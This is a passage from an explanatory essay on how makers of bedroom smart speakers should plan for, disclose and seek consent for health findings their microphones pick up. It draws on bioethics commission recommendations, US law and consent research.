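- Agonal breathing is plainly significant, and someone nearby can start resuscitation within minutes. But nobody has yet shown that a speaker can detect it during a real cardiac arrest at home.
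- Snoring with pauses is significant for some people, and a doctor can arrange a sleep test. Alerts in a mostly healthy population would also send many people for tests that they did not need.
- Slow speech is the weakest candidate, because healthy and impaired people overlap so much in how fast they talk.

It is less clear who should make these judgements for home devices. In medicine, the commission relied on professional bodies and practitioner consensus, and it admitted that few expert lists of secondary findings existed in 2013. For consumer testing, it asked companies to help create industry-wide best practices, including guidance on when to look for secondary findings. It hoped customers would come to expect these practices, giving other companies a reason to adopt them.

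An industry group would know what microphones and models can do, but its members would have a financial interest in what it recommends. They might recommend a search because it sells speakers, or reject one because follow-up is expensive. A society of sleep doctors would have more medical authority but might know little about how a detector performs in a noisy bedroom. It would be sensible for a medical society to decide whether a condition is worth looking for, using performance tests run independently of the manufacturers.

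A third candidate is a body that already evaluates screening, such as the US Preventive Services Task Force. A speaker that checks everyone in the room for a disease is in effect screening people who may have no symptoms. The commission wanted professional and public health organisations to set evidence-based standards for proposed screening programmes, and to take account of the further incidental findings that screening produces. Screening bodies therefore seem better suited than a single specialty to decide whether millions of speakers should listen for apnoea.

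Expert approval would not give a company permission to search a particular home. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics originally advised laboratories to look for its listed variants regardless of the patient's preferences. A similar recommendation that home assistants monitor bedrooms would be much harder to defend, since a lodger isn't anyone's patient and never ordered a test.

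A company may wait years for an expert body to give an opinion. Meanwhile, the commission's advice to researchers suggests a position between the two sides. It told researchers planning for anticipatable findings to consider whether to look for them actively. Learning that a detection is routine would not make a speaker company's resulting findings sought, but the company would then have to decide whether to look for them and record its reasons. If it decided to look, the findings would become secondary. Otherwise they would remain incidental, and the company would still need a plan for any it received.

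This position still distinguishes foreseeing a detection from aiming for it, but doesn't let a company avoid the decision indefinitely. Its weakness is that the company makes the decision itself, at least until an expert body exists. A written record of the company's reasons helps, because outsiders can later compare those reasons with what it built.

### Choosing not to look

A company that decides not to look for illness can cite the commission's Recommendation 14, which concerns secondary findings in research. The commission concluded that researchers have no general duty to look for them. Researchers may look for selected findings that are clinically significant and actionable, provided that they have an ethics board's approval and tell participants in advance.

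The commission's reasons only partly apply to a speaker company. The commission worried that a duty to look would take resources away from producing knowledge that benefits everyone, but a speaker company usually doesn't produce such knowledge. It also contrasted researchers with doctors, who have a strong duty to act in their patients' interests, and a speaker company, like a researcher, is not its users' doctor.

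US law also imposes fairly limited duties on people who lack a special relationship with the person in danger. Kim and colleagues imagine a man in an addiction study whose phone shows that he is back where he last overdosed, while his wearable sensor shows his breathing slowing sharply. They note that the United States has no general legal duty to rescue, and that the relationship between researcher and participant does not normally create one. A researcher who is also the man's doctor might well have such a duty.

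The best reason to deny that a speaker company has a duty to look for illness is probably that looking is itself an intrusion. The company would have to analyse the breathing and speech of everyone in the house, including people who bought the speaker only for music.

Having no duty to look is different from arranging not to find out. The commission objected to studies designed to avoid incidental findings only when avoidance was the explicit purpose. It accepted that researchers might have sound scientific, practical or ethical reasons, including protecting participants, for choices that have the same effect, such as using samples without names attached or leaving some data unanalysed. It went further for clinical care, encouraging doctors to order only the tests they need, partly because this produces fewer incidental findings.

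Audio deletion by home devices gives a further reason to distinguish foreseeing a result from aiming at it. A company that overwrites sound after a few seconds knows it will miss illnesses that it could have found in a year of recordings. If foreseeing a result were the same as aiming at it, a company that deletes recordings to protect privacy would also be aiming to remain ignorant of those illnesses, which is a strange conclusion.

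The privacy reasons for deletion are strong. *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home* (2024) contrasts newer home health devices with the Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder that doctors have prescribed since the 1960s. Everyone who handles a Holter recording works in health care and has a duty of confidentiality. Many companies that make home health devices have no such duty, so their customers often depend on the companies' own privacy policies. Scott Peppet surveyed 20 popular consumer sensor devices and found these protections weak, inconsistent and ambiguous. A company that makes music speakers is even further from medicine, and the safest thing it can do with a recording is delete it.

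A company could still use privacy as a cover. One test is whether it would delete the same audio even if the audio could never reveal an illness. If it deletes everything once the smart speaker has answered, it probably would. But if it keeps recordings for years to improve its advertising and automatically cuts out coughing and gasping before any employee can hear them, it has kept the private conversations and removed only the sounds that might oblige it to act. That looks like the avoidance that the commission warned against.

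Most real cases will be less clear, because a company can have several reasons at once. Its engineers may want to delete audio to protect customers' privacy, while its lawyers want to avoid liability. If the privacy reason alone would have been enough, deletion seems acceptable. The commission objected to designs whose explicit purpose is avoidance, but it did not require everyone involved to have pure motives.

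A company that tells a general model never to mention symptoms is harder to judge. It might do so because most of the remarks would be wrong and would frighten people, or because a remark would prove that the company knew something. Test results would help show which reason applies. A company that has measured how often the model is wrong has a much better case for silence than one that has deliberately avoided measuring it.

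A speaker that deletes its audio can also still make some useful detections. The University of Washington researchers planned for their agonal breathing detector to raise an alarm without storing any sound. So a company can't explain the lack of an emergency alert just by saying that it deletes audio. Deletion does make errors harder to study, since nobody can go back and check what the speaker missed. The company would have to measure the speaker's errors with volunteers who agreed to let it keep their recordings.

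### Two US rules about knowledge

US law has dealt with the relation between knowing and seeking in at least two places, with different results.

The FDA's rule on intended use helps to determine whether a product counts as a medical device. Under the text that eCFR showed as current on 15 July 2026, if a maker knows that people use its product for a purpose that appears in neither its labeling nor its advertising, regulators may treat that knowledge as evidence that the maker intends that use.

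The rule has a narrow exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review before sale. A firm does not count as intending a new use of such a device "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use it in that way. A music speaker with no medical authorisation would seem to fall outside the exception, and so would its use by a family instead of a doctor. Knowledge alone may still not be enough to prove intent in these cases, because the rule lists it as one possible kind of evidence and does not specify how much weight it should carry.

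An earlier FDA rule tied a duty more directly to knowledge. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the version in force in April 2021, which required a manufacturer that knew customers would use its device for other purposes to label it for those purposes. The blog objected that this seemed to make companies responsible for unauthorised uses merely because they knew about them. The FDA had proposed removing the provision in 2015, and the current rule no longer contains it.

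The rule is about knowing how people use a product. A company can know that its speaker picks up snoring without knowing that anyone uses it to check for apnoea. If customers write in to say they rely on it to monitor a parent's breathing, the company knows about that use, and its position becomes harder to defend.

The other rule, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Reporting requirements of providers*), covers child sexual abuse material. An online provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. If the facts indicate only that someone may be planning or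 about to commit an offence, the provider may report them but does not have to.

The same section explicitly does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. Before 2018 the wording was "affirmatively seek", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Congress amended the section again in December 2025, but changed only what the national centre passes on to the police. So a provider that knows of an offence must act, even though it had no obligation to find out about it.

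| | FDA rule on intended use | Law on reporting child abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knows | People use the product for a purpose that it neither labels nor advertises | Facts that point to an apparent offence |
| What follows | Regulators may treat the knowledge as evidence of intent | The company must make a report |
| Whether it has to look | The rule creates no duty to look | The law expressly creates no duty to look |

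Both rules attach consequences to knowledge, but neither treats knowing as seeking. The reporting law is the closer match for home detections because it separates the duty to respond from any duty to search. However, it deals with serious crimes, not illness, and it might not apply to a particular speaker company, depending on what online services the company provides. It also gives providers an incentive not to scan, since a provider that never looks will seldom learn anything it has to report.

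The law's reference to "actual knowledge" also suggests a useful distinction for health findings. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them possess illegal material, but it has nothing to report until it learns of particular facts. Likewise, a speaker company needs a plan because it is nearly certain that some of its customers will have emergencies, but it has a duty to respond to a particular person only if it has knowledge about that person. When a company has such knowledge is uncertain. Section 2258A does not define "actual knowledge", so it offers little help in deciding whether an automatic label in a log that no employee has opened would count.

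## What a plan for foreseeable findings must contain

The maker of the bedroom speaker has to plan for snoring whether or not anyone at the company wants to detect it. The plan's contents depend on whether the findings are incidental or sought. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues made three recommendations to researchers that describe how to prepare for each kind.

| Kind of finding | Recommendation | What researchers should prepare | Equivalent for the bedroom speaker |
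|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental, anticipatable | 12 | A plan for the findings they know are possible, approved by an ethics board | A written decision about snoring, coughing and other known signals |
| Incidental, unanticipatable | 13 | A general process for assessing and managing whatever turns up, also approved by the board | A way to get an unexpected remark by a general model to someone qualified to judge it |
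| Secondary | 14 | A carefully considered decision to look for selected findings that are significant and actionable, with the board's approval | A reviewed case for adding an apnoea detector, with test results |

The commission made no separate recommendation for primary or discovery findings, because its report was mainly about the other kinds. A company that tells a general model to report anything notable has chosen to look for findings, so it should probably follow the advice on secondary findings.

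The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *Researcher Primer* (2014), a short guide to applying the recommendations, suggests planning for unforeseeable findings by sorting them according to their consequences. For example, a research team could decide in advance to report anything lifesaving and nothing of unknown significance. This approach suits a general model because its designers can't list every output it might produce, but they can decide how it should handle any sign of immediate danger.

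According to the primer, researchers who look for a secondary finding should have a specific plan for returning it, but their plan for an anticipatable finding may be to return nothing. If snoring stays an incidental finding, the company may need only a few pages explaining why it won't act on it. If the company starts looking for apnoea, it needs a tested detector and a way to help the people it alerts.

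### Who would review a company's plan

Researchers generally can't begin a study until an ethics board approves it, but a speaker company usually has no such board. Two of the commission's other recommendations involve companies. In Recommendation 2, the commission asks professional groups to list the findings each kind of test is likely to produce, develop best practices for managing them, and share these with clinicians, researchers and consumer testing companies. In Recommendation 17, it asks those companies to help write industry-wide best practices on when and how to disclose findings and when to refer people for care, and to publish them. A music speaker isn't a medical test, so Recommendation 17 applies to it only by analogy.

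The commission doubted that self-regulation would be enough, because companies have conflicts of interest and some may ignore a voluntary standard. But it gave an example of a voluntary standard that became binding. In 2002 the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, a trade association, wrote a code for dealings between drug companies and health professionals. Several states later incorporated it into law, and California requires drug companies to show that they comply.

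An ethics board approves the plan beforehand and advises on difficult cases afterwards. The commission didn't name a substitute for companies. An outside panel could approve the plan if it included a sleep doctor, an engineer and someone to represent lodgers and children. It would need the power to delay a release, because otherwise the company could ignore it. Publishing the plan would also let outsiders compare it with what the speaker does.

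Even a real ethics board may not check much. Bunnik and colleagues noted that ethics committees commonly required imaging researchers to have a procedure for incidental findings without always specifying what it should contain. They proposed seven steps for such a procedure:

1. Anticipate the findings.
2. Inform participants and get their consent.
3. Decide what kind of scans to make.
4. Decide who reviews the scans, and how closely.
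5. Have an expert confirm any abnormality.
6. Tell the participant.
7. Arrange follow-up care.

Researchers must justify their choice at each step, and cost alone is not enough. A panel reviewing a smart speaker could use the same list, with recordings in place of scans. The fifth step would be the hardest to meet, because a speaker that talks directly to the household has no expert to consult.

### Deciding not to tell

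A plan can specify that researchers will not disclose certain findings. The commission accepted that practical constraints may prevent researchers from interpreting or disclosing some findings, provided that a board reviews the plan and participants know about it. Researchers might also withhold a finding because its validity is weak, because nothing useful can be done about it, or because disclosing it might cause harm.

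Validity has two parts. Analytic validity is the accuracy of the measurement, and clinical validity is whether the thing measured is associated with a disease. A smart speaker could measure someone's speech rate perfectly, but that measurement might reveal nothing useful about dementia. A snoring label could lack both kinds of validity, because the software may mistake another sound for snoring, and many people who snore don't have apnoea.

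A finding can be worth disclosing even when no treatment exists. The commission suggested that professional guidelines might also consider "personal utility", meaning that people may use a result to change their priorities or plan for the end of life. They can sensibly do this only if the result is reliable.

Disclosure can cause anxiety and lead to risky follow-up tests. A biobank director told Bunnik and colleagues that researchers should protect people from "five dots on the MRI that mean nothing". A smart speaker can also do harm by announcing private information in front of a lodger.

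*Taking it to the bank* (Graham, Hallowell and colleagues, 2021) discusses why a biobank, which stores health data and samples for future research, might refuse to return any individual findings. It may want to avoid distressing people or giving them the impression that it provides medical care. It may lack the money to interpret results and support the people who receive them. People who learn their results may also change their behaviour, which could distort a long-term study, though this reason doesn't apply to a company that sells music speakers.

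Cost can justify reporting only some findings, but it is a weak reason not to report emergencies. The commission cited an estimate of $1,322 per disclosure for biobank research, including retesting stored DNA, counselling and follow-up. If speaker alerts cost as much, the company in the earlier example of ten million homes would pay about $14 million a year for its 10,899 alerts, or $1.44 per home. The comparison is very rough, since a speaker alert involves no DNA, but it suggests that a large company could afford to respond to rare events.

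Graham and colleagues argue that a biobank's duty to disclose depends on what people have entrusted to it. UK Biobank, for example, tells contributors that it will not return findings from later research on their data. Someone who contributes on those terms has entrusted the biobank with protecting their data, but not with looking after their health. Graham and colleagues compare the biobank to a plumber who notices termites in a customer's house. If the customer asked the plumber to look only at the water pipes, the plumber has no duty to mention the termites.

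This argument gives a speaker company some support for staying silent about snoring, if it has clearly said that it does not look after anyone's health. The argument is less convincing for the lodger and the child, who never agreed to the terms. Many people would also think badly of a plumber who saw termites and said nothing, since a warning takes so little effort.

Graham and colleagues discuss that objection as the duty of easy rescue, the duty to prevent serious harm to someone when doing so takes little effort. They think it seldom applies to research on stored data, because the researchers may be unable to identify the person, months or years may have passed, and a warning may no longer help. When a home speaker detects someone choking, the person is in the same room and a warning could help immediately. Their reasons for excusing biobanks therefore don't apply to a company whose speaker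 detects an emergency as it happens, although they might apply to one that finds signs of illness in last year's recordings.

### Three tiers of disclosure

The commission described a proposal by others to sort findings into three tiers by the benefits and risks of disclosure. The speaker examples in the table are additions and assume reasonably reliable detection.

| Tier | When it applies | The commission's example | Possible example for the speaker |
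|---|---|---|---|
| Should be disclosed | The benefits outweigh the risks | A BRCA mutation, which people can act on | Agonal breathing |
| May be disclosed | The benefits might outweigh the risks, depending on the person's preferences and other factors | Huntington's disease, which has no cure but may affect decisions about having children | Snoring with pauses |
| Should not be disclosed | Disclosure would cause distress without a corresponding benefit | A very small lung nodule in a non-smoker | Slow speech |

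The right tier can depend on the person as well as the finding. A lung nodule in a non-smoker is very likely harmless, but the same nodule might be worth investigating in a heavy smoker. A speaker usually doesn't have its users' medical histories, so its designers have to assign each finding the same tier for everyone.

The middle tier also requires discretion, which researchers would exercise in consultation with an ethics board. A speaker can't do this in the middle of the night. The simplest solution is to let people decide beforehand by offering snoring alerts as a feature that is off by default. If the feature is designed to find apnoea, the company has to test it for that purpose.

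The plan also needs a default for findings not assigned to a tier. In 1999 an earlier US panel, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, wanted researchers to disclose results only in exceptional cases, when a result was scientifically valid and confirmed, had significant implications for the person's health, and could lead to treatment. Several later guidelines instead presume that researchers will return incidental findings. The older default seems better for a speaker's non-urgent findings, because most of them would come from software that nobody has tested for the purpose.

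### Lists drawn up in advance

Like the Dutch centre described earlier, several large European imaging studies list in advance which findings they will and will not report. According to Bunnik and colleagues, some used the protocol of the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch population study, as a model. That protocol includes such a list for brain scans.

A list lets a study make the same decision for everyone, but the list can be wrong. Researchers at the Dutch centre had referred about thirty people with small pituitary cysts to a hormone specialist. Hormone tests and new scans found no hormone disorder in any of them, and the team stopped making such referrals. With so few people, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent. But the team had at least checked whether its referrals helped anyone, while most of the researchers interviewed rarely heard what happened after a referral,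 partly because doctors have to keep patients' information confidential.

Lists are also incomplete, so expert panels discuss unlisted findings and revise the lists with experience. Someone still has to notice a listed finding. Three doctoral students from two centres in the same Dutch city disagreed about whether they were supposed to check scans for abnormalities or only report what they happened to see.

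A list of signals for a smart speaker would also need instructions on whether the software should look for each one, a process for handling anything not on the list, and a way to learn whether past alerts were useful.

### Exercising judgement before the device is on sale

Because medical apps often return results automatically, their designers have to decide beforehand how the app should handle an unusual result. One of the commission's examples was an app that lets people photograph a mole to check for melanoma.

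Designers know less about each user than a doctor would. A Dutch family doctor told Bunnik and colleagues that participants should hear about findings from their own doctors, who know their other illnesses and social circumstances. The designer of a speaker knows only what customers are like on average. But outsiders can inspect and test a design before it affects anyone, and software applies the same rules every time, whereas the doctoral students disagreed about the rules. This consistency also means that a single bad decision will be repeated in every home.

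If a finding isn't urgent, the company could hold the message until the pattern has appeared on several nights or a doctor has reviewed it. Medical review works only if the company pays for enough reviewers. One Dutch centre meant to review every scan but had too few staff. Its researchers noticed a possible tumour in a seven-year-old's scan about a year after taking it, while using the images for something else.

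Designers can also control how people reach a sensitive result. 23andMe put its reports on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease behind a page of explanation, and customers had to choose to continue. All customers saw the same page whatever their result, so seeing it revealed nothing about the result. A speaker with a sleep feature could copy this by telling every user that a monthly summary is ready. If it sent a notice only to people with worrying results, anyone who saw the notice would know the result was worrying.

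A general model makes advance decisions harder to enforce, because it may not follow its instructions every time. The company should play it recordings of each signal on the list, count how often it does what the plan requires, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### A plan for the bedroom speaker

Suppose the speaker labels snoring to remove noise and uses a general model to answer requests. For each signal the speaker might pick up, the company can discard the information, keep it for another purpose without telling anyone, tell someone, or build a proper detector. The following plan is hypothetical.

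| Known signal | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Snoring with pauses | Software can estimate apnoea from sound, but researchers have mostly tested it on people likely to have the disorder | Use the label to remove noise, then delete it. Consider a separate sleep feature |
| Coughing at night | Coughs are easy to hear but have many harmless causes | Stay silent and keep no count |
| Slow speech | Healthy and impaired people overlap | Discard, and never calculate a score |
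| Agonal breathing | A detector worked well on recordings, but nobody has tested it during a real cardiac arrest at home | Build a proper detector with medical partners, and promise nothing until it works |
| A call for help | The meaning is clear, but televisions and children's games produce the same words | Build a detector that asks before it acts |
| Anything else the general model notices | Unknown | Ask whether someone needs help if there seems to be immediate danger. Otherwise say nothing and send test examples to the panel |

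The company then has to set a probability threshold for each action. Let p be the probability that a detection is a real case, B the benefit of acting on a real case, and C the harm of acting needlessly. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Action | B | C | Act when p is above |
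|---|---|---|---|
| Ask aloud whether anyone needs help | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Call the emergency services | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Suggest a sleep test | 10 | 5 | 33% |

Asking a question is nearly harmless, so the speaker should ask even when a detection is probably wrong. But if it asks too often, people lose sleep and may unplug it. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but writing down estimates forces the company to state how many needless alarms it would accept to catch one real emergency.

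The next table compares complete plans for snoring and for a call for help. Snoring has two plans because the company could either stay silent about it or build a sleep feature.

| Part of the plan | Snoring, with no health feature | Snoring, with a sleep feature | A call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of finding | Incidental, anticipatable | Primary, for a user who switches it on | Secondary, if the maker runs the detector unasked |
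| Evidence needed | The label improves speech recognition | Trials in ordinary bedrooms, including shared ones, against a standard sleep test | Trials with acted calls, television and children playing |
| Threshold | Whatever removes noise best | A pattern over several nights | Low for a question, higher for an outside call |
| Recipient | Nobody | The sleeper, if they agreed | People in the room, then the emergency services |
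| Wording | Only if someone asks: "I don't monitor sleep. A doctor can advise you about snoring." | "Your breathing seemed to pause on several nights. A doctor can arrange a test." | "Did someone call for help?" |
| Follow-up | A help page about sleep tests | A summary for the doctor, and a later question about the test result | An open line until someone responds |
| What triggers a review | A proposal to keep the labels, or customers who rely on the speaker to monitor sleep | An update, or many sleep tests that find nothing | A missed call, a needless emergency visit or an update |

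The plan with no health feature is short, but it still requires engineers to delete the labels, and anyone who wants to keep them needs a new decision. The sleep feature needs much more work. If it can't tell the two adults apart, it should send no message, because a warning about the wrong person could lead a healthy partner to get tested and reassure the one who is ill. Asking users for their sleep test results would let the company learn from its alerts, as the Dutch team did from its pituitary referrals.

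All three plans should also cover missed findings. Several researchers told Bunnik and colleagues about participants or relatives who had asked, after an illness, whether an earlier scan had shown it. In one case a woman had died, and a scan from eight months before showed a small abnormality that the researchers had missed when they reviewed it. A family may also ask whether the speaker picked up the sound of someone struggling to breathe. If the company has deleted the audio, its staff should be ready to say they can't find out.

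### When someone calls for help

The company can wait for several nights of data or a doctor's opinion about snoring, but a call for help leaves no time for either. The people in the room have to confirm the finding, as an expert normally would, so the speaker asks them whether something is wrong and gives them a chance to cancel. The University of Washington team planned a similar step for its agonal breathing detector.

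If nobody answers the speaker, the person may be unconscious, or the television may be on in an empty room. The speaker could check for other evidence, such as the sound of a fall just before the cry for help, or whether it was playing a film itself. The company must decide in advance how long the speaker should wait and what evidence is enough for it to call someone outside the home.

Some calls for help come from people under attack. If the assistant asks aloud whether they need help, it could warn the attacker. The attacker might also be the account holder, who could cancel the alert or read a record of it. The company should get advice from people who work with victims of domestic violence before it decides what the assistant says, who receives the alert and who can cancel it. A silent call to the emergency services might be safer in these cases, but it would remove the household's chance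 to stop a false alarm.

The plan must also specify what the speaker should do if it detects a life-threatening emergency after someone has switched off health messages. The commission told researchers in a similar position to consult an ethics board, but there is no time to do that while someone is choking, so the company has to put the question to its review panel before release and program the answer into the device.

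## What people in the home must be told and asked

Once a company has decided what its bedroom speaker will do with each signal, it has to explain those decisions to the people who live with the device. In Recommendation 1, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues asks clinicians, researchers and consumer testing companies to describe the findings that are likely to arise or that they will look for, and to explain how they plan to manage them. Recommendation 15 applies only to the testing companies, and covers the findings they "could or will discover and disclose" as well as those they know they will not disclose.

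The two wordings differ for rare events. A speaker company might leave out cardiac arrest because it is not "likely to arise" in any particular bedroom, but the company would have to admit that the speaker "could" detect one. The "could" wording suits a home device better.

The commission also wanted customers to understand, before they agree, that a company without clinicians owes them less than a doctor does and may limit its duties by contract. The maker of a smart speaker should say this plainly, because people could easily mistake the device's comments on their breathing for medical advice.

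### What to say about each kind of finding

The commission asked for different information about each kind of finding. The wording for the speaker is hypothetical.

| Kind of finding | What people should hear about | What the speaker's maker could say |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental, anticipatable | The nature of the findings | "The microphone picks up snoring and coughing. We label snoring to remove noise, then delete the label. We won't tell you about either." |
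| Incidental, unanticipatable | The possibility that they will occur | "The assistant may say something about your health that we did not foresee. Nobody has tested such remarks." |
| Secondary | A thorough description of what the company will look for | "If you turn this on, the speaker will count pauses in breathing all night," followed by its error rates, who sees the result, how long the company keeps it and how to stop |

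A company can tell people more about a deliberate search than about a remark it never expected the assistant to make. It should have tested the detector used in the search, but it has no error rate for the unexpected remark. If the company tells a general model to report anything notable, it can't list every possible result, so it should tell people that and give some uncomfortable examples.

People can be told which findings they will not receive, as 23andMe did by publishing a list of conditions that it would not report. Without such a list, people may take silence as reassurance. *The Right to Know* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2018) cites interviews in which people who had genetic tests took the attitude that "no news is good news". The paper suggests telling people at the start that an absence of findings doesn't mean they are healthy.

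The choice of numbers matters too. The commission advised clinicians to give absolute risks, because a tenfold increase sounds alarming even if it is only from one in a million to one in 100,000. For a speaker, sensitivity is the figure most likely to mislead. In the earlier illustration of ten million homes, the company could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 90 percent of emergencies, even though only about 1 alert in 12 was real. The household needs to know the share of alerts that are real to decide how to react to one.

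### When telling people is not enough

Recommendation 15 is about giving customers enough information to decide whether to buy, which is reasonable for findings that come with something the customer wants. A speaker cannot pick up requests for music without also picking up some background sound, so a person who buys one after an honest warning has accepted that it will sometimes pick up snoring, but has not agreed to let anyone study their sleep.

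People must be asked separately whether they want the speaker to search for illness, because it can play music without doing so. The commission advised that patients who do not want the result a test is designed to give should not have the test. Someone who does not want to know about apnoea should likewise be able to leave apnoea detection off and still play music.

The commission asked consumer companies to describe secondary findings, not to offer a separate choice about each one. But most of the customers it had in mind had ordered a health test, whereas the couple ordered a music player.

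| What the speaker does | Is it enough to inform people? |
|---|---|
| Labels snoring to remove noise, then deletes the label | Yes, if they learn of it before buying |
| Answers requests with a general model that may remark on health | Yes, if they can also stop the remarks |
| Counts breathing events overnight | No, each sleeper should choose |
| Searches last year's recordings for a new sign of illness | No, and agreeing to the original recording does not cover it |

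The choice has to cover whether the device looks for a problem as well as whether it reports one. Suppose the couple decline sleep alerts, but the speaker keeps counting pauses without reporting the total. The company still has information about their sleep. Schaefer and Savulescu discuss an account by Graeme Laurie that bases the right not to know on control over personal information. On that account, researchers may not even analyse incidental findings without the participant's consent. Turning off a sleep feature should therefore stop the counting.

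### What the 23andMe cases show about warnings

23andMe warned customers in its terms of service that they might discover troubling things about themselves, and gave the example "your father is not genetically your father". This is almost exactly what happened to Jackie, the customer whose mother then admitted to an affair.

The website had listed her brother as her uncle, but he turned out to be her half brother. "I looked in the mirror and thought, who is this person?" she said.

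The warning was accurate and quite specific, but it was in a general document that customers saw before buying. The result came from the service that finds relatives, which she joined later. Choosing to join that service separately did not prepare her either. People can agree to look for new relatives without considering that the service will also check the ones they already have. Still, a single case cannot show that a better warning would have helped, since this kind of news might shock anyone.

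The result also revealed something private about Jackie's mother, although only her children had agreed to the test. Every day, a home device can reveal private information about people who have not agreed to its use.

The company placed a warning much closer to the result in its locked reports. Before opening the Parkinson's disease report, customers read that the disease has no known cure, that a rare mutation substantially raises the risk, and that the test cannot show for certain who will become ill. They also read that the result might matter to their relatives and that later research could change its meaning.

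Clicking to continue is weak evidence that someone has understood a page, and the commission gave no figures on how customers coped with what they learned. But the warning concerned one disease, and customers could still choose not to continue after reading it.

The case of the marathon runner whose doctors found a brain tumour shows how much timing and wording matter. They told her about it after she woke from a coma and called it an acoustic neuroma, but she only vaguely remembered the conversation. About six months later, her own doctor mentioned "that little brain tumor", and she was stunned because nobody had used those words before.

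Buyers of a bedroom speaker should get a general notice before purchase, and anyone about to turn on a health feature or open a result should get a specific one. When the speaker says a finding aloud, people have no chance to choose not to hear it, which is a good reason to keep findings that aren't urgent out of conversation.

### Agreeing out loud

Asking by voice seems natural for a device without a screen. Amazon lets Alexa users approve data sharing this way. An outside application (a "skill") says why it needs the data, Alexa reads out the permissions, and the user answers "I approve" or "no".

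Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, identify four problems with this:

- Alexa asks again after eight seconds of silence, which puts people under pressure to answer. They are also in the middle of a task, and refusing will probably end it.
- Speech conveys little information. Amazon's sample request takes about 20 seconds, but it does not identify the developer or say whether the permission covers one person or the whole account.
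- People cannot withdraw their consent by voice, and the request does not tell them how to withdraw it.
- Alexa and the outside skill use the same voice, so a skill could imitate the official request without users noticing.

The paper bases its argument on Amazon's documentation, privacy law and earlier research, so it does not measure how well people understand what they approve. It discusses sharing names, addresses and phone numbers, and a health feature would need a much longer explanation. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, a 300-word description of apnoea detection would last two minutes, and the listener would then have eight seconds to respond.

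Removing the time limit would help, but how and when the speaker asks is also a problem. Seymour and colleagues cite research on phones in which people were more likely to grant permission when an app asked in the middle of a task, especially if it gave little or no reason. A company that wants a considered answer should therefore ask on a screen, when nobody is in the middle of using the speaker. The speaker could check a few weeks later whether the person still agrees, as the paper suggests, and should accept a spoken instruction to stop at any time.

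A voice also doesn't reliably show who is agreeing. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), a later study of expert opinion, notes that voice profiles, which are meant to recognise a particular user, have had high error rates. A child or guest could say "I approve" and turn on a feature that monitors everyone in the bedroom.

### What people understand about the device

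Agreement means little if people misunderstand what the device does. For their 2026 study, Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults who had already used a voice assistant to report health data. The researchers made cards based on each person's use of the device and on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing in a way that fits the setting. Whether it fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what it contains and on what terms it is shared.

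The participants did not know who could access their data and had trouble telling built-in functions from outside applications. The researchers concluded that the participants did not understand the device well enough to give proper consent. At first the participants expressed little worry, but the cards brought out more specific concerns. A study of five people can't show how common these misunderstandings are, but it suggests that a company should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its customers understand the device.

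Need can also affect how freely people agree. Green, Polite and colleagues (2025), in *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants*, showed 26 Black older adults in the United States proposals for an assistant that would guide them through recovery from serious illness. They saw value in it for people without a carer, but were reluctant to use it themselves unless in extreme need. Their reasons were concerns about privacy and accountability, a lack of cultural relevance, and the stigma of ageing and disability. They reacted to videos and storyboards, so they might feel differently about a device they had used.

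Someone who accepts monitoring only because they have no other help has still made a choice, which may be sensible. But the company shouldn't treat that choice as agreement to anything beyond the help they need.

A company should ask people in the home only about matters that depend on what they want. In *Smart homes, private homes?*, Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues (2017) interviewed 20 researchers on a British smart-home project and found that they often saw user choice as the solution to ethical problems. Birchley and colleagues warn that relying on choice could burden users with problems they cannot resolve. For example, a household cannot judge whether a detector's error rate is acceptable if nobody has measured it. The company has to make that decision before it offers the feature.

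The smart-home researchers also tended to think of privacy more as control over data than as freedom from being watched. But one of them, a video specialist who would have accepted cameras in her own home, did not want microphones there. She worried that people would keep thinking, "Every single word I say will be recorded." Promising to delete recordings only partly addresses this concern, because people may still censor themselves.

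### Several people and one microphone

Medical consent usually involves one person, who can refuse a particular test before it begins. A bedroom speaker listens for years to whoever is in the room, and its software changes over time. The person who accepts the terms can consent only for themselves and perhaps for a young child.

*Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses a fictional near-future example to examine assistants that look for early signs of cognitive impairment. It lists "bycatching" among the main challenges, alongside consent, privacy and regulation. In fishing, bycatch is whatever the net brings up besides the intended fish. An assistant that monitors a grandmother's speech for signs of dementia would also pick up the speech of her husband, carer and grandchildren.

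The grandmother's consent cannot solve this problem, even if she fully understands the device, because the others have not consented. Discarding their data afterwards only partly solves it, since the software has to process a voice to tell whether it is the grandmother's. Simon and colleagues argue that designers need to build ethics into such tools from the start. For example, a device could analyse speech only during a short exercise that the grandmother chooses to start.

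*A Blockchain-Based Consent Platform for Active Assisted Living* takes the stricter position that carers, people who share the home and legal guardians must also consent, even to a device as simple as a smart thermostat. This is the right standard for a search for illness, but many homes would have to leave the feature off. If four people in a home decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

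People in the home differ in how easily they can refuse:

- The buyer can refuse by returning the speaker, and should know before buying that other people's health information may reach the account.
- The buyer's partner sleeps in the same room and needs an independent choice about sleep detection. Agreeing to have a speaker in the bedroom is not enough.
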